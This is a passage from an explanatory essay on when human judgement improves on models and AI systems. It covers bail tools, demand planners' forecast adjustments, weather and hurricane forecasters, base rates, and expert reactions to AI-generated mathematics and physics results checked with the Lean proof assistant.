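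Differences in feedback may also have contributed. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never learns of the mistake, and when a released defendant is arrested again, the new case usually goes to another judge. A hotline worker is somewhat more likely to learn of a mistake, because a family in trouble may prompt another call to the same hotline. This explanation is a conjecture, since neither research team measured the effect of feedback. It would fit the finding that experience did not make the judges more accurate, because Kahneman and Klein's second condition for expertise is practice with rapid and clear feedback. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who later commit misconduct.

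The studies also differ in how their cases arose. In Allegheny County, a computer fault determined which scores were wrong, and the researchers examined all of the affected calls, whether or not a worker had consciously disagreed with the tool. In the bail court and the offender studies, officials chose when to override, so the overrides include every case they wrongly treated as an exception. As with Professor Glotz's broken leg, a modest number of these mistakes can outweigh the real exceptions.

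Whether an agency gains from letting staff override a tool therefore depends partly on how often the tool malfunctions. In the bail court, discretion added 2.4 cases of misconduct per 100 releases while the tool worked. If discretion also prevented 20 per 100 while the tool malfunctioned, a hypothetical figure, it would reduce misconduct overall only when malfunctions affected more than about 11% of cases. Few agencies would knowingly keep a tool that malfunctioned that often, but Allegheny County's workers used one for two and a half years without realizing it.

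## Forecasters who adjust a model's forecast

Forecasts are easier to study than bail decisions, because a company can keep both the model's forecast and the version a person changed, and compare each with what happened. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done outside. Some of the best records of changed forecasts come from weather services and from demand planners, who forecast how much of each product customers will buy.

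### How planners change a forecast

A large manufacturer or retailer may need thousands of forecasts every month or week. Software produces the first version by extrapolating past sales, often giving recent sales the most weight. Planners then review the forecasts with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and change the ones they think are wrong.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, give four reasons why planners adjust a model's forecast. Planners may know about a coming event that the model leaves out, such as a promotion or a strike. They may also want the forecast to match a budget, want to feel that it is their own, or mistake a random movement in sales for a trend. Only the first reason gives them an advantage over the model.

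Companies measure the benefit of a change by its forecast value added:

value added = error of the model's forecast − error of the planner's forecast

Petropoulos and colleagues also use a ratio that shows what kind of mistake a planner made:

ratio = (planner's forecast − model's forecast) / (actual sales − model's forecast)

A perfect change has a ratio of 1. A ratio between 0 and 2 means the change helped, a ratio above 2 means the planner went much too far, and a negative ratio means she moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

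Suppose a planner changes two forecasts. She lowers the first because it includes extra sales from a supermarket's annual June promotion, and she has heard that the supermarket cancelled it this year. She raises the second slightly because last month's sales were good.

| | Large downward change | Small upward change |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planner's forecast | 600 | 1,050 |
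| Actual sales | 550 | 970 |
| Error before the change | 450 | 30 |
| Error after the change | 50 | 80 |
| Value added | 400 | −50 |
| Ratio | 0.89 | −1.67 |

The small change does little harm by itself, but eight like it would cancel the benefit of the large one.

### Four companies in Britain

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

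*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives the detailed figures. Planners at the three companies that made medicines, food and household products changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. Planners at the fourth company, a retailer, changed 14% of the forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The retailer had only four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week.

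The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme cases, and the share of changes that went in the wrong direction.

| Changes | Model's error | Planners' error | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21% |

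Planners' larger changes were more often in the right direction than their smaller ones. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes went the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. At the retailer, only 36% of the smaller upward changes went the right way.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the poor upward changes mainly to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They found no evidence that planners had expected the effect of a promotion too early. If timing were the problem, planners who had just made a change in the wrong direction would seldom do so again in the next period, but 43% of the upward changes that followed such a mistake at the manufacturers were also in the wrong direction.

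Planners' changes to forecasts at the manufacturers reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the companies had banned upward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points, but this figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts planners changed, the working paper's figures imply that the improvement under a ban would have been about 9 points.

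The retailer's upward changes doubled the average error, but its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the highest demand, rather than predicting sales. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 as a precaution. The company still called the result a forecast, and other managers could easily have mistaken it for the most likely level of sales.

This confusion is hard to eliminate. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, ran an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when they knew the company had a high target for keeping products in stock. They report that earlier experiments found such targets influenced forecasts even when the experimenters told participants to give the most likely level of demand and paid them for accuracy.

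### How the measure affects the result

Percentage errors exaggerate the harm from upward changes to a forecast. Suppose a planner twice raises a forecast from 100 units to 150. The first time, sales are 50, so her change increases the error from 50 units to 100. The second time, sales are 200, so her change reduces the error from 100 units to 50. The average error stays at 75 units. As a percentage of sales, however, the error rises from 100% to 200% the first time and falls only from 50% to 25% the second, so the average percentage error rises from 75% to 112.5%.

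Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, avoided this problem by dividing the planners' average error in units by the model's for each product and combining the ratios with a geometric mean. That way, a product whose error doubled and one whose error halved would cancel out. They applied the method to an extended set of 6,882 forecasts from the maker of household products. By this measure, upward changes reduced errors by 4%, downward changes by 29%, and all changes together by 10%. By the usual percentage measure, the same changes raised the average error from 34.5% to 37.2%.

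Downward changes still did much better, but they may be less accurate than they look. If a planner lowers a forecast and the company stocks less of the product as a result, it may run out, and sales then cannot rise above the lower figure. The four-company study compared forecasts with actual sales, which leave out customers who wanted the product when it was out of stock.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in the same way. Forecasters' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Results varied widely, and Fahimnia and colleagues cite an earlier version in which the share of products improved ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across datasets. The analysis confirmed that upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse and that downward changes,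 especially large ones, typically helped.

### Private information or a plausibility check

The planner who heard about the cancelled promotion had private information, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. She might have made the same change without that information. If the product had never sold more than 600 units in a month, a forecast of 1,000 would look wrong to anyone who knew its sales history, and she would be lowering it because of a plausibility check. Company records would show the same 400-unit reduction in both cases.

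Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes succeed because planners are likely to make them only when they have reliable private information. Making a large change takes some nerve, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Planners at every company except the medicine maker named promotions as their main reason for changing forecasts.

Other results suggest that plausibility checks also contributed. When the manufacturers' planners lowered forecasts, the average error fell by 20 percentage points, but the median error fell by only 5. Much of the benefit therefore came from a minority of forecasts with very large errors, as the gross-failure model predicts. The models were also poor enough to need checking. At two of the four companies, planners could have done better by assuming that sales would be the same as in the previous period. The large errors are ambiguous evidence,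 though, because an extreme percentage error can also mean that sales collapsed, which the planner might have known about in advance.

If planners were looking for implausible forecasts, they missed many. The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left unchanged had a median error of 13.6% but an average error of 60.5%, so some must have been far off. Using the previous month's sales as the forecast would have reduced the average error to 37.5%.

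The pooled analysis found only weak evidence that planners effectively used information the model lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, give a large error in the previous forecast as an example of what prompts an adjustment. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that rare large errors can make people lose trust in a model without good reason.

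Nobody can determine how many of the four companies' changes were plausibility checks, because the planners did not keep usable records of their reasons. Three of the companies had software with a notes field, but planners filled it in so irregularly that they could not use it to explain their own past changes. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent make the changes instead and support each one with evidence.

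### What weather forecasters add

Meteorologists get better feedback than most planners, and some weather services systematically check the changes meteorologists make. In *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) compared automated forecasts with the official forecasts edited by meteorologists at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The researchers often expressed the benefit in days of lead time. A one-day gain means that a three-day forecast becomes as accurate as a two-day forecast used to be.

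| Forecast | Effect of the meteorologists' changes |
|---|---|
| Temperature, Northern Territory, dry season of 2016 | Less accurate |
| Extreme heat, summer of 2019–20 | About 1 day gained at short range |
| Wind on high mountain peaks, summer of 2017–18 | More accurate |
| Wind in south-western Western Australia, winter of 2023 | 1 to 2 days gained at short range |
| Daily chance of rain | 0.5 to 1 day gained |

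The meteorologists in the Northern Territory did not know their changes were making the temperature forecasts worse, because they could not see the scores at the time. After seeing the scores, they mostly left the automated forecasts alone, and their short-range forecasts gained more than a day of lead time in the following seasons.

Loveday and colleagues found that the meteorologists they worked with were right to think they could improve forecasts of extreme heat. The usual average score did not show this improvement, but a score that counts only errors involving temperatures in the top 3% for each weather station did. That score covers every day, including days when extreme heat was forecast but did not occur, so meteorologists could not do well on it simply by always predicting heat.

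The largest gain in the table came from knowing about a specific fault. Some weather stations in Western Australia measured wind at a non-standard height, which distorted the data used to calibrate the automated forecasts and made those forecasts too low. Meteorologists who knew this could raise the forecasts systematically, without having to find any individual forecast implausible.

Once people can describe such a correction, software can often apply it. The bureau interviewed meteorologists about how they improved forecasts of mountain winds, then automated similar techniques. In a test on past data, the automated version was more accurate than the official forecasts for five to seven days ahead, partly because people do not always make the correction.

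The UK Met Office has a comparable record for solar flares, which can disrupt radio communications. According to *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017), the statistical model tended to overestimate the probability of a flare. Forecasters generally lowered the model's probabilities, which brought them closer to how often flares occurred but did not improve the highest ones.

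Forecasters make some adjustments for reasons other than accuracy. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes a rule for most of tropical Australia in summer. Whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, meteorologists raise the chance of thunderstorms to at least 30% so that a thunderstorm symbol appears in the public forecast.

### Hurricane forecasters and AI models

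Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The AI models that forecasters began using in 2025 instead learn patterns from past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these patterns are too subtle for a person to find unaided.

The center's forecasters consult many models before they issue an official forecast. *Forecast Verification Report* (2026), by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, compares the official forecasts for 2025 with those of the models. The official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go were more accurate than those of almost every model, including the usually reliable combinations of several models. Google DeepMind's AI model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the AI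 model did especially well from two to five days ahead.

By early September 2026 the gap had widened. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's storm track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones five days ahead. Forecasters would have predicted tracks more accurately that season if they had always copied this model, but they could not have been sure of this in advance. The figures also cover only part of one season.

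Human forecasters have remained more useful in predicting a storm's strength. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), DeepMind's model was best for most periods in 2025, and the official forecast was second. The two were about equal in the first part of the 2026 season, when a combination of models that corrects for each one's known bias did better than either. Cangialosi and colleagues also report that official forecasts were better than the models at predicting when storms would strengthen rapidly.

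Hurricane forecasters' written discussions also contain useful information. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026), Azizi, Tam and colleagues trained a model to predict wind speed 24 hours ahead from 13 measurements of a storm and its surroundings. Adding the text of the discussions reduced the average error from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. This does not prove that human judgement beats a good model, because forecasters also describe other models' predictions and may have newer data, since they issue the discussions at least three hours after the time of the measurements.

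Forecasters' trust in an AI model depends on what they know about its faults. Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist, advises people to be wary when the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts shows a weak hurricane, because it severely underestimates storm strength. A forecaster who judged all AI models by DeepMind's record would have trusted this one too much. A correction the centre introduced in August 2026 cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season, but it does not yet apply to the sets of multiple forecasts that professionals prefer.

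Forecasters also distrust sudden changes. A model may move a hurricane's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours. Forecasters usually wait to see whether a shift lasts before they follow it fully, since a large jump in one run often disappears in the next. The center accepts some loss of accuracy because officials planning an evacuation need a stable forecast.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows how hard it is to judge forecasters' adjustments to a model's forecast. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a more easterly path, while the official forecast moved east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast reached the right track sooner.

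### How good base rates are

A base rate can itself serve as a forecast. The National Hurricane Center compares its track forecasts with those of CLIPER5, a simple model that uses a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. In 2025 the official errors for Atlantic storms were 52% smaller than CLIPER5's at 12 hours and 72% smaller at 48 hours. Someone who adjusted the official track towards the historical pattern would usually make it worse, but could still use the pattern to spot a forecast that had a storm moving in an absurd direction.

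Base rates are more useful when the alternative is a person's own optimistic plan. Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s, has three steps:

1. Find a group of similar past cases.
2. Establish the range of their outcomes.
3. Place the new case within that range, and depart from the middle only for a specific reason.

Kahneman's own example was a team he put together to write a school textbook. The team expected to finish in about two years, but the book took eight. After they had made their estimates, one member, an expert on such projects, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought of this when he made his own estimate.

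A demand planner can use the method to check whether a colleague is too optimistic. Suppose that 18 of the last 20 promotions of a product raised its sales by between 10% and 60%. If the marketing department expects the next one to double sales, the planner should ask what makes it different. Fildes and Goodwin helped design software that displays the results of similar past promotions to help planners make this comparison. *Forecasting* describes a study in which a database of comparable cases improved planners' adjustments to forecasts.

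The difficult step is choosing the group, because a narrow one may have too few cases to show the range of outcomes and a broad one may include cases that work differently. Even a well-chosen group is useful only while the process that produced the outcomes stays the same.

### When the past stops being a guide

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) underestimated how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

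Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on other tests in the tournament, and the superforecasters did so by more. That pattern is stronger evidence of error than one surprise, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times. Expecting AI to improve at its past rate is normally a sensible use of base rates, but the rate was rising.

An outdated prior also affects how people judge later evidence. Suppose two people still held these probabilities, 8.6% and 2.3%, in July 2025, and both heard a report of a gold-level score. If such a report was 20 times as likely to appear if the score was real than if it wasn't, the first person would put the chance that it was true at 65%, while the second would put it at 32% and reject a correct report.

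People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that old data no longer apply. At one of the four companies, planners never used sales data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different". Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had tested this belief, and some planners gave the model only six months of data. A better sign of change is a run of recent errors in the same direction, like the warm readings that the resident with the thermometer kept rejecting.

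### Correcting a forecaster as good as oneself

Machines have also caught up with people at forecasting world events. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. A professional who learned in early 2025 that she forecast better than a bot should no longer rely on that experience.

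The comparison scored people and bots separately, so it does not show how well people correct a bot's forecasts. But if the two are equally accurate on average, a disagreement alone gives a person no reason to think that the bot is the one that is wrong. The natural response is to average the two forecasts. For numerical forecasts whose errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r,

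error of the average = error of either forecast × √((1 + r)/2)

If the errors are independent, averaging reduces their standard deviation by 29%. If the correlation is 0.8, perhaps because the person and the bot rely on the same news reports, the reduction is only 5%. Most people are also less accurate than a team of professionals, so they should usually give their own forecast less than half the weight. A person needs a specific reason, such as a fact the bot did not have, to move further from the bot's forecast.

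Fildes and colleagues tested a form of averaging on the four companies' forecasts by halving every change the planners had made. In data set aside for testing, halving the manufacturers' upward changes reduced the average error from 42.5% to 38.1%, but ignoring those changes would have reduced it to 32.3%. Halving the retailer's downward changes raised the error from 23.6% to 27.8%, because many of them were already too small.

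## Expert expectations and AI results in mathematics and science

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so a mathematician who doubts one can't compromise the way a planner can by averaging a model's forecast with their own. Mathematicians have always had to decide which proofs from strangers are worth reading. AI systems now produce proofs of famous open problems faster than experts can study them, and some contradict what those experts believed.

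### Ten signs that a proof is wrong

In January 2008 several people asked Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, about a paper that claimed a fast way to tell whether two networks have the same structure. He replied, without having read it, that it did not cross his plausibility threshold. The proof contained an error, and its author later withdrew it. Aaronson then explained in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* how he decides within ten minutes whether a solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He worried that he might dismiss a genius or spend his life proofreading the work of cranks.

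Aaronson did not sort his signs, but some test the mathematics and others test how the authors present it.

| Sign | What it tests | Use on a paper written by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The authors do not use TeX, the standard typesetting software | Presentation | None, since any language model can write TeX |
| They do not understand the question | Content | Unchanged |
| The method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps false, and they never discuss this | Content | Unchanged |
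| The method conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention | Content | Unchanged |
| Firm claims turn into hedges by the end | Both | Weaker, since a model can keep the wording firm |
| The paper plunges into technicalities without a new idea | Both | Unreliable if the model buries its idea |
| It does not build on earlier work | Both | Weaker, since a model can easily add citations |
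| It wastes space on standard material | Presentation | Unreliable, since correct AI proofs do this too |
| It dwells on practical or philosophical importance | Presentation | Weaker, since a model can leave this out |
| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Content | Unchanged, but only as good as the expert's sense of the problem |

A conflict with an impossibility result is close to proof of error, as is a customer's age of 200. Aaronson once spent four months proving such a result, and could later reject papers that contradicted it without reading them. A method that proves too much is nearly as strong a sign of error. Aaronson later added an argument that the 2008 paper had this fault, because its approach, if it worked, would also have shown that P equals NP, which few experts believe. P equals NP means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

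Aaronson called the last sign the slipperiest, but often decisive. He compared it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes, then told you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you never crossed an ocean, so you are probably in Chinatown. Applying the sign takes judgement, and informed readers can disagree. One commenter objected that a celebrated proof, which showed that computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, also lacked a new idea, ignored earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson saw a big new idea in the same paper, with serious number theory behind it.

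Signs of presentation, such as whether a paper was written in TeX, worked because people who had not learned the habits of the field had seldom learned its mathematics either. Aaronson estimated that at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs failed the TeX test. If 2% of correct ones also failed, a wrong paper would be at least 30 times as likely to fail as a correct one. Once everyone uses a language model to write up their work, no paper fails the test, so passing it is no longer evidence that a paper is correct.

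Some features of writing that make experts suspicious of a proof now appear in correct proofs. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model proved a theorem about games between players who share quantum states, one of the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version ten years earlier and had always meant to return to the problem. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complained that the write-up explained routine material at length, then introduced the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. Such writing would normally make him suspect that the authors were hiding something. He presumed the proof was correct anyway, because OpenAI had also supplied a version that a computer could check.

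### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The AI result that most clearly contradicted a common expectation concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ altogether. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A programmer can cut a large grid into quarters, treat the quarters as the entries of a two-by-two grid, and then cut up each quarter in the same way. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. Since 2 to the power 2.81 is about 7, Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps.

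The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Work when a large grid doubles in size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Textbook method | 8 times as much |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.52 | Arnold Schönhage, 1981 | 5.7 times |
| 2.37 | Best method known in 2024 | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | The true value, proved in 2026 | 4.8 times |
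| 2 | The value many experts expected | 4 times |

The exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be lower than 2, because a computer has to write down all n² entries of the answer. Many researchers thought it was exactly 2. The best known exponent had been falling towards 2 for decades, though the 2020 record lowered it by only about 0.00001. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology said in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), adding that scientific thinking is hard to tell apart from wishful thinking. Strassen did not believe 2 was possible.

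Nobody had strong evidence for or against an exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the best lower bounds showed only that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least some fixed multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n². These bounds were compatible with an exponent of 2, because a fixed multiple does not affect the exponent.

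In early October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that matrix multiplication methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. Other researchers soon confirmed it. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit method, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a new proof. Pass's proof is not fully independent, because it generalises one of OpenAI's constructions, but it replaces the original's indirect argument with a step-by-step construction that readers can follow and run.

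On 24 November OpenAI released a second proof, 111 pages long, that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof supposes that some method beats 9/4. One could then use that method repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate part of the proof shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster method cannot exist.

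Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was shocked by the value of the exponent. Over the decades he had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that it was 2. He had been sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher number either. He was more shocked that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2, a task he had never expected to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

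A reader who shared Aaronson's view of the difficulty had reason to suspect any proof, whatever number it reached. OpenAI's proof also implied much more than its title stated. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that one part of it breaks a long-standing barrier for ordinary logic circuits. In 2008, readers might have taken such an extra result as a sign that the method proved too much. But OpenAI's paper discussed the connection to circuits, and the stronger result was not known to be false.

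Aaronson did not reject the proof, and wrote the day after its release that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. In 2008 he had left who wrote a proof out of his list of signs that it is wrong, because he considered judging by reputation elitist. By 2026 he was relying mainly on the source, since the companies had repeatedly backed their results with computer-checked proofs. His rule is less safe for results without that backing. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unchecked manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October after somebody found a sign error.

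### What a formal proof check covers

Lean, the software that checked the 9/4 proof, is a proof assistant. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small core program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the earlier steps and a few standard axioms. The outcome does not depend on whether the result is surprising, how clumsily the proof is written, or who wrote it.

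In 2008 Aaronson compared people who wanted all proofs to be formal to people who tell an emergency doctor that patients should have worn seat belts. They were right, but their advice did not help the patient on the table. Formal proofs took far too long to write. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) starts from an old estimate of 40 hours to formalise each page of an undergraduate textbook, and supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page proof of September 2026 about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI formalised in 17 hours.

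Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Vidmar, who writes the newsletter *The AI Architect*, points out that Lean does not guarantee that this statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind. A person still has to compare the two, which is far less work than reading the proof. Maier calls the file containing the 9/4 statement short and readable, while Go Check Yourself counts more than 250,000 lines in the formal proof behind it.

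The file describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the answer to equal the matrix product exactly. It defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach. A reader has to check whether each definition means what it should. If the file had left out subtraction, for example, Lean could have accepted a valid lower bound that did not apply to Strassen's method, which needs subtraction.

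The real file does leave out division, which OpenAI's written theorem allows. This gap is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers. The file also omits the paper's more precise claim that multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n of 2 or more. For 256-by-256 grids, that is at least 131,072 operations, twice the number of entries in the answer. Anyone who uses this bound has to rely on the written proof.

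Outsiders can test a formal statement as well as read it. Go Check Yourself, a website that audits such proofs, rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof and ran it through two checking programs, which both accepted it. It then looked for a subtler problem in the result about logic circuits. A theorem that every circuit of a certain kind must be large would be true but useless if no circuit of that kind existed. As a plausibility check on the statement, the auditors constructed such a circuit and proved in Lean that it works.

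The fluid-flow proof shows that a result can be correct and still disappoint, because a problem can have more than one version and a proof checker cannot determine which one matters. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Its official wording allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof depends on such a force. Scientific American reports that this solves the problem as written, but not the version many experts imagine, which has no external force.

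Aaronson has little patience with people who dismiss these results over minor differences between the written proof and the Lean proof. He is right that such differences do not undermine a theorem Lean has accepted. A difference between the formal statement and the theorem people want to use is more serious, because the proof may then prove the wrong claim.

### When the experts' answers were wrong

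Most scientific results do not come with a formal proof, so researchers have to compare an AI's answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Each had a definite answer that was hard to guess, usually because a specialist had changed the conditions of a calculation from a recent paper. The researchers marked the final answers but not the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and programming tools, answered 49 correctly.

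Chandra and colleagues initially gave the model a lower score, marking several more of its answers wrong because they differed from the specialists' solutions. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

These first markings rested on more than a plausibility check, since an expert had done the calculation. Even so, all but one of the apparent errors turned out to be the expert's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that expert re-grading found marking errors in leading physics tests. When a system and an expert disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the better the system, the more often it will be the expert.

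Comparing the model's answer with the specialist's reveals a mistake only when the two differ. If both made the same mistake, the answer counted as correct. Chandra and colleagues say some specialists had used AI tools on their own solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The weaker models in the test made some errors that would have been obvious to an expert. Two of them applied formulas for five dimensions unchanged to a problem in four. Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 46 problems correctly, made subtler errors. In one case it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data given in the question. A physicist skimming the work would probably have caught the first kind of error much more often than the second.

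Models can also reject something that is right. Without web access, Astra declared two of the problems unsolvable, but both had solutions.

### Two papers the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with no answer key. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, spent six days on each question, with $3,000 for running costs and further credits for experiments. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data reaching a prediction model. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. A researcher from the original persona study led the review of one result, and a researcher from the data study reviewed the other.

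Both papers failed: the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on changing data scored 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The agent had apparently hand-picked the five main personality traits it studied, used little training data without justifying the amount, and measured the traits in a way that might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent concluded no useful signal existed after trying a few from inside the prediction model without success. He also found no original contribution. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

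The reviewers checked the papers in detail, although "bizarre" sounds like a plausibility judgement and a reviewer who had spent months on the same question could hardly avoid having expectations. They tied their objections to particular choices of data, measures and inferences. They did not rerun the experiments or show that the agent's findings were false, and the evidence in the paper was too thin to settle whether a useful signal exists.

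An AI reviewer that the agent consulted throughout the project gives the experts' verdict some support. It never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the same objections, for instance that failing with six hand-designed statistics does not prove that nothing would work. But it saw only papers that the experts also rejected, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it was recognising poor work or would have rejected any paper.

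The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach more harshly. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same weaknesses. Two questions are still too few to show how well agents do research in general, and both models are now out of date.

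The two studies are compatible. A physicist whose numerical result differs from a model's can recalculate to find the mistake, but calculation can't settle whether an experiment was worth doing or whether six failures justify a general conclusion. Those questions depend more on expert judgement, and they have no exact answer that would reveal when the experts are mistaken.

### How much a formal check should count against surprise

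Bayes' rule shows how a checked proof can overturn a confident expectation. Suppose an expert gave a 1% chance that the exponent of matrix multiplication was above 2. Suppose also that, if it was above 2, there was a 10% chance that an AI would have proved it by now. If the exponent was 2, any apparent proof that it was higher would contain an error, and the chance of such an error going unnoticed depends on how carefully someone has checked the proof. The figures in the table are invented.

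| What the expert has seen | Chance of seeing it if the exponent is 2 | Odds that the exponent is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A long written proof | 2% | 1 to 20 |
| A proof that Lean accepts, with a statement nobody has read | 0.1% | About even |
| A proof that Lean accepts, with a statement experts have confirmed | 0.001% | About 100 to 1 |

On these figures, the expert is right to doubt the written proof until it passes the full check. Her surprise is a good reason to have the proof checked and to read the formal statement with particular care, because most of the remaining risk lies in that statement once Lean has accepted the proof. After people have confirmed the statement, her surprise is no longer a reason to doubt the theorem.

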